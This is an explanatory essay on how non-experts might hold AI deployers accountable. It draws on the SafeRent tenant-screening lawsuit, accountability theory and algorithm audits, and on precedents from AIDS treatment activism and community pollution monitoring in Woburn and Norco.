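# Can Non-Experts Gain Enough Technical Standing to Hold AI Deployers Accountable?

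## What would it mean for non-experts to hold an AI deployer accountable?

Landlords, employers, lenders, schools and public agencies use AI systems to make or shape decisions about people, most of whom have no training in statistics or computing. Whether these people can make an organization answer for what its system does to them depends partly on law and power and partly on knowledge. To show that an automated decision was wrong, a person usually has to make a claim about how the system works and find someone who will take it seriously. People without scientific credentials have gotten technical claims taken seriously before, most famously in AIDS drug research and in monitoring industrial pollution.

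A rental application in Massachusetts shows how the difficulty arises with software. In the spring of 2021, Mary Louis applied for an apartment run by Metropolitan Management Group. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69 percent of her rent. Metropolitan turned her down because of a low score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. Louis sent references from two landlords showing she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years, as ABC News reported in *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She ended up in a less desirable area, paying $200 more a month, and sued both companies.

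In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, the federal judge Angel Kelley (2023) set out the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them, which a court must accept as true at that stage. The SafeRent Score ran from 200 to 800. It combined credit history, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and evictions, but left out the voucher. SafeRent did not disclose the weight of each factor or the specific sources of its data.

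To challenge the rejection, Louis needed to know that a score existed and what had gone into it. She also needed evidence that it misjudged tenants like her, and someone with a duty to listen and the power to change the result. She learned about the score from the rejection letter, and her rent record was evidence against it. But she didn't know what had gone into the score, and she had no one to appeal to who had that duty and power. Her co-plaintiff Monica Douglas was also rejected after a SafeRent screening, but by a different landlord, which accepted appeals. A local housing advocacy group helped her appeal, and she got the apartment. The appeal reversed that one decision but did not change the score.

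### Developer and deployer

SafeRent was the developer here, the organization that builds an AI system or trains its model. Metropolitan was the deployer, the organization that uses the system on people. A company that offers its own model to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is both. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reserve "deployer" for intermediary firms that adapt a model for a particular use.

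Responsibility can fall between the company that uses a score and the company that supplies it. Metropolitan chose the minimum score it would accept, but it could not alter the algorithm and did not know how SafeRent calculated the number. Its letter told Louis that a third-party service had denied her tenancy. SafeRent argued in court that it was not a landlord and had no authority to make housing decisions. Judge Kelley declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The federal Fair Housing Act covers conduct that makes housing unavailable, whoever engages in it, and the complaint plausibly alleged that SafeRent's sole control over the scores amounted to control over the decision. But in a Connecticut case against the same company, under an earlier name and over a different screening product, the court found after a trial that the plaintiffs had not proved that the company made housing unavailable.

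The gap is wider where more firms contribute. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) describe hiring systems that combine one vendor's résumé reader with another's ranking algorithm and an employer's own cutoff. A résumé reader that shows no bias when tested alone may contribute to discrimination once it is combined with the other parts, and every party can believe that it has complied with the law. They also argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. They worked from published literature and regulations and did not inspect a live system, so this claim is better taken as a warning than a finding. It is hard to dispute the milder point that different parties know different things. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' weaknesses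 but not how customers will use the models, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. People often use "accountable" more loosely, as praise close to "responsible" or "open". Bovens's narrower definition makes it possible to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

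The actor is the person or organization whose conduct is at issue. The forum is the particular person or body to which the actor answers, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The actor must be obliged to give the forum an account, although the obligation may be informal. A statement to the world at large does not count as accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. When several firms have contributed to a system, identifying the actor takes some technical knowledge.

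The actor then explains to the forum what it did and why. A forum that does not know what to ask for may learn very little. For example, it might accept a list of the factors in a tenant score without noticing that the weights are missing.

Questioning requires the most knowledge. According to the complaint, SafeRent combined its factors by their statistical significance in predicting "lease performance". A forum that understood statistics would ask whose leases the company had studied, what it had counted as bad performance, and whether tenants with vouchers had done as badly as their scores predicted. If nobody in the forum can ask these questions, "lease performance" goes unchallenged as a justification for the scores.

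Judging an AI deployer requires a standard and a measurement. The standard is usually legal or moral, and anyone can argue about it. The measurement may be simple arithmetic on figures that are hard to get. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, which Sharma and Molamohammadi discuss, a hiring procedure has an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants pass a screen, the ratio is 0.70 and the procedure fails the test. Non-experts can do this calculation if they have the counts, but the employer or its vendor may be the only ones who do.

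The consequences may be damages, a fine, a lost career or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a fault and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability because without it the actor is only supplying information. Imposing consequences requires power more than knowledge, though designing a good remedy requires both. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop issuing scores for voucher holders for five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). ABC News reported that SafeRent also agreed to have any new screening score it plans to use validated by a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs. This gives the tenants a say in a technical question they could not have settled alone.

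Transparency and consultation, which companies and governments readily offer, fall outside this definition. Accountability requires transparency, but publishing a document does not oblige anyone to scrutinize it. Consultation lets people tell an organization what they want before it makes a decision, but gives them no right to a justification afterwards.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, especially those of the European Union. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI and keeps sanctions as a requirement. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum, which is the more useful change here. Louis could not compel SafeRent to explain anything or penalize it for a poor explanation, so she was not its forum. A court could do both, but she had to bring the matter to one. For most non-experts, holding a deployer accountable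 means getting some forum to act, then giving it claims and questions good enough that an evasive reply won't satisfy it.

### Technical standing and its substitutes

A person has technical standing when experts, officials or courts accept that they must answer her technical claims on their merits. Legal standing, the right to bring a particular case before a court, is separate. In American federal courts, a plaintiff has legal standing if she has suffered an actual injury, the injury is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a favorable ruling would probably redress it. Louis met this test because she ended up in a worse apartment at a higher rent. She did not need to know how the algorithm worked. A statistician who had found a flaw in the score but suffered no injury from it would not have had legal standing.

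Her technical claims met more resistance. The plaintiffs argued that the SafeRent Score would lead landlords to reject Black and Hispanic applicants more often, because it relied heavily on credit history and the median credit score in October 2021 was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. The companies objected that credit history was only one input and that the complaint contained no data on actual housing decisions. Kelley found the inference sufficient for a complaint and declined to penalize the plaintiffs for their "informational disadvantage", since SafeRent had not disclosed the weights. She left the question of which factors drove any disparity to a later stage. The case settled before then and SafeRent admitted no fault, so the tenants won real consequences without a ruling on whether they were right about the score.

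Political pressure can also produce consequences without such a ruling. Voters, strikers and boycotters may force an organization to drop a system even if nobody has examined any claim about it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars. This protest gave the company's engineers no claim to refute. Such pressure may work faster than argument, but a deployer that gives in to it learns only that people object, and may buy a replacement with the same fault.

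A group with money can hire its own experts. The court or agency then has to answer the expert, but the group relies on that person's time and judgment, and has them only while it can pay. Cohen and Suzor say civil society groups are often held back by a lack of technical expertise and resources, and see organizing as a way to pool both. People also combine these routes. Louis, for example, had lawyers, a community agency as co-plaintiff, and a supporting statement from the US Department of Justice.

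### How a model turns inputs into outputs

The ways a score can be criticized depend on how it is produced. Suppose a company wants to predict which tenants will pay their rent. It collects records of past tenants, each listing some facts known when the tenant applied and whether the tenant paid. It picks a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program starts with arbitrary values for these numbers, computes a prediction for each past tenant, compares it with what happened, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the company freezes the numbers and applies the resulting formula, called a trained model, to new people.

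An invented example, far simpler than a commercial product, might look like this:

score = 500 + 0.5 × (credit score − 650) − 40 × (past-due accounts) − 90 × (evictions)

An applicant with a credit score of 590, three past-due accounts and no evictions gets 500 − 30 − 120 = 350. If the landlord's minimum is 400, she is rejected. The training program, not anyone at the company, calculated the 40-point deduction for each past-due account from the records. People chose which facts to include, which outcome to predict and where to set the minimum. Sixteen years of paying rent on time and a voucher don't affect the score, because the formula doesn't include them. A tenant who has never heard of a parameter can see that leaving these out is a mistake, if someone tells her what the inputs are.

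Anyone who obtained this formula could read it, but larger models are harder to understand. The model behind a chatbot converts text into numbers and passes them through billions of parameters to produce the next piece of text. The developer has every parameter on its computers, but the behavior comes from all of them acting together, and no line in the file corresponds to a rule. A model like this can therefore be too complex to understand even when none of it is kept secret. Asking the chatbot for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, because it will produce a plausible explanation that, as Reed and colleagues note, has no necessary connection with the truth.

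### Audits and black-box access

Outsiders can still test what a model does. An algorithm audit is an independent test of an automated system against stated expectations, meant to support accountability. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish internal audits from external ones. An organization's own staff carry out internal audits, and the organization rarely shares the results. Regulators, researchers or civil society groups carry out external audits. Kun explains that the method comes from studies of housing discrimination. Researchers sent pairs of closely matched testers, who differed clearly in one respect such as ethnicity, to the same landlords and recorded over many visits whether the landlords treated them differently.

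With software, the auditor can submit matched applications. This takes black-box access, the ability to give a system inputs and see its outputs without seeing its code, weights or training data. With the toy formula above, two applications that differ by one past-due account would score 40 points apart. An auditor who knew that the score was a weighted sum of these three facts could recover the whole formula from four well-chosen applications. With a large model, the auditor learns only how it behaves on the inputs tried, however many queries they make.

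Louis had even less access than this. A rejected tenant sees at most one output, for one set of inputs, and cannot test how the system would treat a different applicant. Auditors who cannot query a system directly have to collect evidence of its behavior from outside, such as the results many people received.

### Who counts as a non-expert

One of the plaintiffs, the Community Action Agency of Somerville, could already do some of that gathering. It helps people with low incomes find housing, and in one year it had worked with 29 tenants who held vouchers. Its staff often met clients with excellent rental histories and debts unrelated to rent, and leasing agents often told them that only applicants with good credit would pass the screening. Without seeing any code, the staff had noticed a pattern that no single tenant could see. This is lay expertise, meaning technical knowledge that people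 without formal credentials have gained by teaching themselves, through experience, or both. But an agency of this kind meets the people whom landlords turn away, so it cannot tell from its own files how often the score is right.

"Non-expert" therefore covers people with very different skills, including a tenant who knows one case thoroughly, a caseworker who knows dozens, a nurse with years of clinical training but none in statistics, and a patient who has spent a year reading research papers. They share only a lack of credentials in the field whose claims they dispute. Some can discuss that field fluently with its specialists, a few can do the specialists' work, and many can do neither but can still be right about what went wrong. Being right does not by itself give them credibility, meaning the capacity to win supporters for their claims and have them accepted as authoritative. The sociologist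 Steven Epstein studied this kind of credibility among AIDS activists who set out to change how doctors tested drugs.

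## How did AIDS activists become credible to medical researchers?

American doctors reported the first cases of AIDS in 1981, in five gay men, and in 1984 scientists linked the disease to a virus, later named HIV, that destroys the immune system. No drug worked against it. By the mid-1990s AIDS activists, many of whom had started with no scientific training, were voting members of committees that oversaw AIDS drug research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Epstein gives the standard account of how they got there in an article, *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), and a book, *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), drawing heavily on interviews with activists, researchers and officials. Scholars had cited the article 1,654 times by June 2024, according to Joubert's encyclopedia entry on it.

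### What a drug trial needs from patients

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States. In the 1980s it usually asked for three phases of trials in people. Researchers used a small Phase I trial to look for side effects and a workable dose, a longer Phase II trial to test whether the drug worked, and a larger Phase III trial to compare it with other treatments. The three phases typically took six to eight years.

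In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients by chance to receive either the new drug or a comparison, such as an existing treatment or a placebo (an inert pill that looks the same). This makes the two groups alike on average, so if one group does much better, the drug is the likely reason. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking what, which keeps their hopes from biasing the results.

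The first drug to pass such a test against HIV was AZT. In its Phase II trial, 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo. When the trial's monitors stopped it in September 1986, 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT had died. The FDA approved the drug six months later. The trial was a clear statistical success, but the method could only succeed if enough patients on the placebo fell ill or died, and the rules forbade them to take other medicines during the trial.

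Some trial participants pooled their pills to lower the risk of getting only placebo. In Miami, patients opened the capsules and tasted them, since AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. The manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, then made the placebo bitter too, and patients reportedly began taking their pills to chemists for analysis. This kind of cheating can make a drug look less effective than it is. Suppose 20 percent of patients would die on a placebo and 10 percent on the drug. If half the placebo group secretly takes the drug, that group's death rate falls to 15 percent, and the trial shows only half the real benefit. Researchers said blood tests showed little cheating, but they still needed patients' cooperation to run a trial, which gave patients bargaining power.

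### From buyers' clubs to protests

At first activists mostly wanted access to drugs. In early 1985 people with AIDS learned that ribavirin, an experimental antiviral drug, cost two dollars a box in Mexican border towns, and couriers began smuggling it past US customs. Buyers' clubs grew out of this trade. They imported unapproved treatments, sold them cheaply and shared information about them. By October 1987 there were ten in the United States. Martin Delaney, a business consultant who had smuggled ribavirin himself, announced the opening of Project Inform in 1985, a San Francisco group that set out to study the drugs patients were already taking. The next year John James, a former computer programmer, used his newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* to urge activists to study the research themselves instead of relying on experts to interpret it.

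Some patients went further and helped run trials. In May 1987 a group of activists asked Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute in charge of AIDS treatment research, to recommend inhaled pentamidine to prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Fauci refused because there were no data on whether it worked. An organization of patients and doctors in New York and a group of physicians in San Francisco then tested the drug themselves. In 1989 the FDA approved it based on their results, the first time the agency had relied solely on community-based research. Doctors were essential to both studies, so this is stronger evidence of what patients can do with professional allies than of what they can do alone.

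ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in early 1987 and soon had chapters in other cities. On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand protesters gathered at FDA headquarters in Maryland, some lying under mock tombstones. Police arrested about 200. ACT UP's New York chapter had prepared a 35-page handbook for the protest that covered the FDA's history, its approval procedure and the groups its rules excluded from trials. Two weeks later, activists met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, recalled that they chose to raise only about five of their forty or so demands.

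By May 1990, when more than a thousand people protested at the NIH, the activists had shifted their main focus from the FDA to the federally funded trials in which researchers tested drugs. Faster approval was of little use if there were few drugs to approve. Demonstrations could get researchers' attention, but activists needed technical standing to explain what was wrong with a trial's entry rules. Epstein identifies four tactics they used to gain it.

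### Learning the language

Mark Harrington had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP in New York. One night he stayed up listing every word he would need to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary that ACT UP distributed to its members. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, took home a stack of papers about a foot high on a single immune-system protein and understood none of them. After about ten readings, she decided that medicine, like surfing, was a subculture with its own slang.

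Activists often learned in the reverse of the order a university would teach. They started with the protocol, or rules, of a single trial because patients had been asked to join it. Then they worked back to how the drug acted, how the virus reproduced and how the government ran its research. In New York, Iris Long, who had worked as a pharmaceutical chemist for 20 years, taught newcomers.

Once activists could discuss the science, professional norms obliged researchers to consider their arguments on the merits. Lein, who wore a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, found that people dismissed her on sight but reluctantly took up her points when she spoke. Douglas Richman, a virologist who ran AIDS trials, said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first lecture to his group, but he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor. Fauci said some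 activists had no idea what they were talking about, while others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists. Richman and Fauci were speaking in 1994, after years of working with the few activists they praised.

### Speaking for patients

Researchers had to find enough patients for each trial and persuade them to take the assigned pills and nothing else. Activists could influence both. Their newsletters and public meetings shaped what patients thought of a drug, and one group published a booklet with a checklist of questions to ask before joining a trial. Activists also had useful information for trial designers. Fauci credited them with a better feel than the investigators had for what would work in the community.

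Activists used this position in a dispute over access to unproven drugs. Ellen Cooper, head of the FDA's antiviral division, argued that if patients could easily get these drugs outside trials, few would enroll, and research that could help everyone would slow or stop. Delaney answered that the restrictions were already ruining the research. Patients lied or even paid bribes to get into trials, shared pills, and dropped out when they discovered they were on a placebo. If people who only wanted the drug could get it elsewhere, he said, those who stayed in the trial would be more likely to follow its rules. In June 1989 Fauci adopted this reasoning, saying it was unnecessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to make patients join. He backed parallel track, a plan by ACT UP's New York members to give a drug free to patients who could not take part in a trial, once it had passed Phase I.

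The activists' claim to represent patients was weaker than their command of the science. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who later went to medical school, said she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists. Donald Abrams, a gay researcher, asked what right they had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too. Researchers had reason to work with the activists even without proof that they spoke for every patient, because the activists could help or hinder them in recruiting enough volunteers and could bring hundreds of demonstrators to their door.

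This leverage came from the way drug research works, and most people subject to automated decisions lack it. SafeRent could score Mary Louis whether or not she approved of its methods, and if she had refused the screening, she would only have lost the apartment sooner.

### Making fairness a question of method

Early AIDS trials enrolled mostly white gay men. In 1989 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of adult AIDS patients in the United States but 20 percent of participants in the main federal trials. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28 and 11 percent. Until 1986 researchers routinely barred women of childbearing age, even those who weren't pregnant and didn't plan to be, because they feared harming a fetus or being sued.

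Activists objected to narrow trials on two grounds. They argued that excluding people was unfair because trials were often the only way to get a promising drug. They also argued that narrow trials produced less useful knowledge because a drug tested on one kind of patient might act differently in others. A researcher who dismissed the first argument as politics still had to answer the second. For example, a 1991 study of AZT in veterans' hospitals reported that white and "minority" patients responded differently. The investigators had combined Black and Latino patients because there were too few to analyze either group separately, so nobody could tell from the result what a Black or a Latino patient should do.

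The scientific argument was not always as strong as the moral one. Cooper pointed out that patients differ in countless ways, and that there was no prior reason to expect race and sex to be the differences that mattered. Fauci thought researchers could learn whether a drug acted against the virus by testing it on almost anyone, but needed varied patients to learn how best to use it. Not every excluded group wanted to join trials, either. Many Black Americans did not see a place in an experiment as a benefit, because they remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades to observe the disease.

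### Taking sides in an existing dispute

Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a viral infection of the retina. He could not join a trial of one drug for the infection because he had already tried another. He said his roommate was putting off treatment to remain a "pure subject" for a better trial later. Jim Eigo, a New York activist, reported that researchers at one site had screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the drug ddI and found only three eligible.

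Researchers defended such rules as necessary for clean data, but their own profession was divided on this. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, distinguished two views of what trials are for. In the "fastidious" view, a trial should study similar patients under tightly controlled conditions, so that nothing obscures the drug's effect. In the "pragmatic" view, it should include the varied patients and conditions of ordinary practice, because doctors will use the drug there. A Yale ethicist repeated the distinction in a 1986 book, and James passed it on to readers of *AIDS Treatment News* in 1988, giving activists a respectable name for the kind of trial they wanted.

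AIDS activists found allies among the government's statisticians. At an AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's plan for treatment research, although the group handing it out made her nervous. Many of her margin notes expressed dismay at what the activists had misunderstood, but at other points she found herself asking, "You mean, we're not doing this?" She discussed the plan with her colleagues and then invited activists to join their working group.

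David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, argued that participants could take other medicines without spoiling a properly randomized trial. Randomization spreads the people who take them across both groups, so the comparison remains fair. He also wanted trials to admit patients with abnormal laboratory results, since doctors would end up giving them the drug anyway. Paul Volberding, who led a large AZT trial, said that broader entry rules make a trial's results apply to more people but make the trial less efficient.

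In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles, one by Byar and fellow statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher, that supported much of the activists' program, including broader entry rules for trials. Few of the ideas were new. Many were already routine in cancer trials, and the activists brought them to AIDS research, which was not using them. Their task would have been far harder if no one with credentials had agreed with them. Epstein explains why their criticism persuaded people, and the philosopher Chloé de Canson has since offered a theory of why it was sound.

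### Negotiating inside, protesting outside

All four tactics involve argument, but Sarah Schulman, a writer who co-directs the ACT UP Oral History Project, puts more weight on disruption. Her book *Let the Record Show* covers ACT UP's New York chapter from 1987 to 1993 and draws on 188 interviews with surviving members, as The Advocate reports. In a passage quoted in *Acting Out* (A Gathering of the Tribes, 2021), she argues that the activists could never have won if people had expected them to be orderly, reasonable and polite.

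In one of Schulman's examples, a pharmaceutical company had cut off a drug trial. Rick Loftus, an ACT UP member who later became a doctor, told the company that if it did not come to a meeting, "a bunch of green-haired weirdos" would be screaming outside its office. The company came and worked out a resolution with Loftus, who was calm, according to INTO's *Sarah Schulman Remembers Everything*. Activists also divided roles at demonstrations. Jay Blotcher wore a suit and tie to deal with reporters while others lay in the street yelling, according to Xtra Magazine's *What people got wrong—and what Sarah Schulman wants to get right*. Schulman told Blind in *A Clear View of the World* that five people cannot bring about a change on this scale, which is a useful corrective to accounts built around a few brilliant self-taught negotiators.

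The two accounts overlap, since Epstein also says that protest was necessary at points and that the threat of more gave weight to specific requests. They differ over whether protest or technical knowledge mattered more, which is hard to determine from the evidence because the same people often used both. For example, in early 1989 about fifty activists attended a hearing on the approval of cancer and AIDS drugs and dangled their watches to show that time was running out. Louis Lasagna, the expert on trials who chaired it, remembered their odd clothes and theatrics, but he also said they seemed to have read everything he had ever written and quoted whatever suited them.

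Protest and knowledge probably helped the activists in different ways. The FDA protest gave them more leverage at the meeting two weeks later, and their preparation let them use it to ask for particular changes. Ellenberg went looking for ACT UP's document at a conference where activists had disrupted the opening ceremony, but its content persuaded her to invite them in. Experts can politely ignore a group that has only knowledge, and a group that relies only on protest can stop things but may be unable to say what should replace them.

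### What the activists changed

Activists' first gains were in access to drugs. In July 1988, the head of the FDA announced that patients could import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. He was speaking at a conference where protesters held signs accusing the agency of killing them. Parallel track followed, and by 1992 the FDA also had a procedure for approving drugs for life-threatening diseases on early evidence.

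Researchers widened the trials' entry rules, enrolled more varied patients and let participants take other medicines, including those that prevented the infections AIDS brings on. Activists also gained seats on FDA advisory committees, hospital research ethics boards and community boards set up by drug companies. On the NIH review committees, they could speak and vote on which studies received funding. A four-year campaign by ACT UP helped widen the government's definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women, which mattered for access to benefits and studies.

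Epstein describes the result as advisory power. Scientists still designed and ran most trials, and the activists never took sole control of any scientific question. But researchers now had to explain a trial's rules to activists who could tell a good reason from a poor one.

### Who got to be an expert

Few of the leading activists had scientific credentials, but most had other advantages. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP's New York chapter, 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white and 35 percent had done some postgraduate study. Gay communities included doctors, lawyers and journalists, had organizations that predated the epidemic, and could raise money. Harrington had grown up with *Scientific American* in the house and said he never felt intimidated by science. Someone with less schooling, less free time or less experience arguing with officials would have found the same glossary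 much harder.

Eric Feldman raised a related objection in *AIDS and Objectivity*, his 1997 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. He noted that Epstein writes of "the AIDS movement" but draws his evidence mainly from gay activists in particular organizations. The objection is fair. The four tactics worked for a well-connected group with a deadly disease and a ready-made community, and the book can't show how they would work for people without these.

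Expertise also created a hierarchy among the activists. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz, who studied the New York chapter, distinguished its "lay expert" members from its "lay lay" members, who had not mastered the science. The lay experts spent more and more time with researchers and began to see problems as researchers did. Some other activists resented white men's better access to officials and feared that the insiders were being co-opted. The same worry has returned now that AI companies invite their critics in. Epstein found little or no evidence that the activist insiders had been fundamentally co-opted, though he thought their outlook had changed.

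In 1992 New York's Treatment & Data Committee, to which Harrington belonged, left ACT UP and became the Treatment Action Group. Schulman's account of the split emphasizes race and gender, and some argue that these tensions contributed to ACT UP's decline, according to the Wellesley Centers for Women's review of *Let the Record Show*. The tensions showed in the early 1990s when Schulman publicly suggested that Larry Kramer, the playwright who had helped start ACT UP, refer journalists to a woman or a person of color in the group. Kramer asked whether they shouldn't use "our best people", according to *Good Activist, Bad Activist* in the London Review of Books.

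Learning the science also changed some activists' minds. In 1988 ACT UP's New York members wrote that giving a placebo to seriously ill people was unethical. Within a few years nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no effective treatment existed. Byar had argued that a placebo was sometimes the quickest way to a reliable answer and therefore in the patients' interest, and Eigo came to agree for some short trials. Delaney, who had run his own study, without a placebo group, of a drug derived from a Chinese cucumber, admitted in 1990 that finding answers took much longer than he had thought. As hopes of a quick cure faded, several leading activists, especially on the East Coast, moved back toward the fastidious trials they had once attacked. Others accused them of losing touch with patients.

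The activists had strong reasons of their own to want reliable results, because they or their friends would be taking the drugs, and the AZT they had fought to get approved had proved toxic and only moderately helpful. Their change of mind about placebos can be read as capture, but it is also what one would hope for from people who take evidence seriously and have learned what placebos are for.

### The dispute over early approval

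The sharpest disagreement was over how much evidence a drug needed before patients could buy it. Trials that waited for patients to fall ill or die took years. Activists, particularly in San Francisco, wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement used in place of outcomes such as illness or death. The obvious candidate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. Activists argued that if a drug raised the count, the FDA should approve it provisionally and require the company to finish its trials afterward.

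Everyone agreed that a patient with a falling CD4 count was likely to get sicker. Ellenberg pointed out that this did not make the count a good test of a drug, because a drug could raise the count without improving the patient's chances. Certain heart drugs, for example, had recently been found to triple the risk of death from sudden cardiac arrest even though they improved the accepted markers for heart disease. Both sides could cite a new analysis of the original AZT trial, which found that patients whose CD4 counts rose on AZT did better than those whose counts did not, but that AZT helped patients more than the rise in their counts could explain.

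Delaney told an FDA advisory committee in February 1991 that long trials that measured survival were becoming impossible, because patients would not stay in them for two or three years while better drugs came along. Epstein finds this more than slightly disingenuous, because Delaney's own group, Project Inform, told patients about new drugs through its newsletters and public meetings and so encouraged them to switch. In New York, Barr and others also wanted drugs sooner, but worried that early approval done badly would make it harder to collect good data.

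Meanwhile, many patients had stopped waiting. In 1990 researchers reported on 56 patients who took AZT with a related drug, ddC. The trial was designed to find a safe dose and had no comparison group, but among patients on the higher doses, CD4 counts rose by an average of about 120 cells per cubic millimeter of blood, from below 100. Underground laboratories began making ddC, and buyers' clubs sold it. One club director estimated that as many as 10,000 people may have been taking it by late 1991. Some doctors sent their patients to the clubs.

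The advisory committee accepted CD4 counts as a marker for this family of drugs. In July 1991 it voted five to two to recommend ddI, based partly on CD4 results from a trial still in progress. Several members regarded their vote as a policy decision rather than a scientific endorsement. Deborah Cotton of Harvard, who voted no, feared that other companies would apply for approval with inadequate data and that patients would have little reason to stay in the trials.

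When the committee met again in April 1992, the first of the larger ddI trials had finished, despite Cotton's fear, and the drug's effect on CD4 counts had correctly predicted a benefit to patients. The committee voted eight to three to recommend ddC for use with AZT, on condition that later trials confirm the benefit. The following year, new evidence cast serious doubt on using CD4 counts to judge AIDS drugs.

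## What happened when residents measured pollution themselves?

People who live near a chemical plant lack the leverage that patients had over AIDS researchers, because the plant can operate and a regulator can license it without their cooperation. Some residents have tried to make up for this by gathering evidence. Research involving laypeople is called community science when they run it themselves to study a problem affecting their community, and participatory science when professional scientists run it and invite them to take part. The best-known pollution cases combine the two.

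### Counting leukemia cases in Woburn

In January 1972 doctors diagnosed leukemia in Jimmy Anderson, a three-year-old in Woburn, Massachusetts, an industrial city north of Boston. His mother, Anne, kept meeting other Woburn parents whose children had the same rare disease. She suspected the tap water, which smelled and tasted bad, but could not get officials interested. In 1979 the state closed two of the city's wells, G and H, after tests found high levels of trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent. Anne's minister, Bruce Young, put a notice in a local newspaper asking families to report cases of childhood leukemia. He and Anne marked the replies, about a dozen, on a map and found that half were close together. Jimmy's doctor, who had doubted her theory, then alerted federal health officials.

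The sociologist Phil Brown called this "popular epidemiology". Epidemiologists study how disease is distributed in a population and why. In Brown's version, residents without scientific training gather the first data on who is ill and where, then recruit experts and steer them toward the question the residents want answered. He also thought that scientists are trained to avoid announcing a link that doesn't exist, while parents are more afraid of missing a real one.

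In 1981 state and federal investigators confirmed that Woburn had had 12 cases of childhood leukemia in about a decade, compared with 5.3 expected from national rates. If cases occur by chance, a city with an expected count of 5.3 will have 12 or more in about one of every 120 such periods. The United States has thousands of communities, so some will have an excess this large by chance. The investigators could not link the cases to the water, and they had no good data on which households had been drinking from the two wells.

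By then the families had formed a group, For a Cleaner Environment, and found two Harvard biostatisticians, Marvin Zelen and Steven Lagakos, who were willing to investigate further. The Harvard team trained more than 200 volunteers, who telephoned about 5,000 households to ask about pregnancies and children's illnesses. The researchers worked out each household's exposure from a state model of the city's pipes rather than from what residents believed they had drunk. In 1984 they reported that leukemia was more common among children with more exposure to water from the wells.

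Critics objected that volunteers who already blamed the water might have asked leading questions, and that worried parents might remember more illnesses. The pipe model did not guard against these biases, though a leukemia diagnosis is harder to misremember than a minor complaint. The state health department's follow-up, completed in the 1990s, compared 19 children who had developed leukemia with 37 who had not. The odds of leukemia were about eight times higher if the mother had drunk water from the wells during pregnancy, and the risk rose with the amount of exposure. But with so few children, the margin of error ranged from a slight reduction in the odds to a more than ninetyfold increase, so the study supports the families' claim but does not prove it.

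Eight families also sued two companies, W. R. Grace and Beatrice Foods. The judge divided the trial into stages, and in the first stage the jury considered only whether the companies had contaminated the wells. In 1986 it cleared Beatrice and found against Grace. The judge then ordered a new trial because the jury's answers were inconsistent, and Grace settled for a reported $8 million. As in the SafeRent case, the plaintiffs received money before anyone ruled on their central technical claim, which in this case was that the water had made their children ill.

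### How a bucket samples the air

Woburn's residents could count cases but needed a laboratory to find out what was in the water. Activists in Norco, Louisiana, went further by sampling the air themselves. From the late 1990s until 2002, Black residents of Norco's Diamond neighborhood campaigned against a Shell chemical plant that stood fifty feet from some of their homes. They wanted Shell to buy their houses so they could move. To show that the air was dangerous, they used a homemade sampler called a bucket.

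*Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) gives the closest account of how the device worked and how officials received it. Gwen Ottinger, who studies science and the public, interviewed about five regulators and ten industry scientists and engineers, mostly in 2002 and 2003. She also volunteered for the groups that promoted the buckets, which makes her a sympathetic witness, though much of her article explains why the buckets achieved less than their users had hoped.

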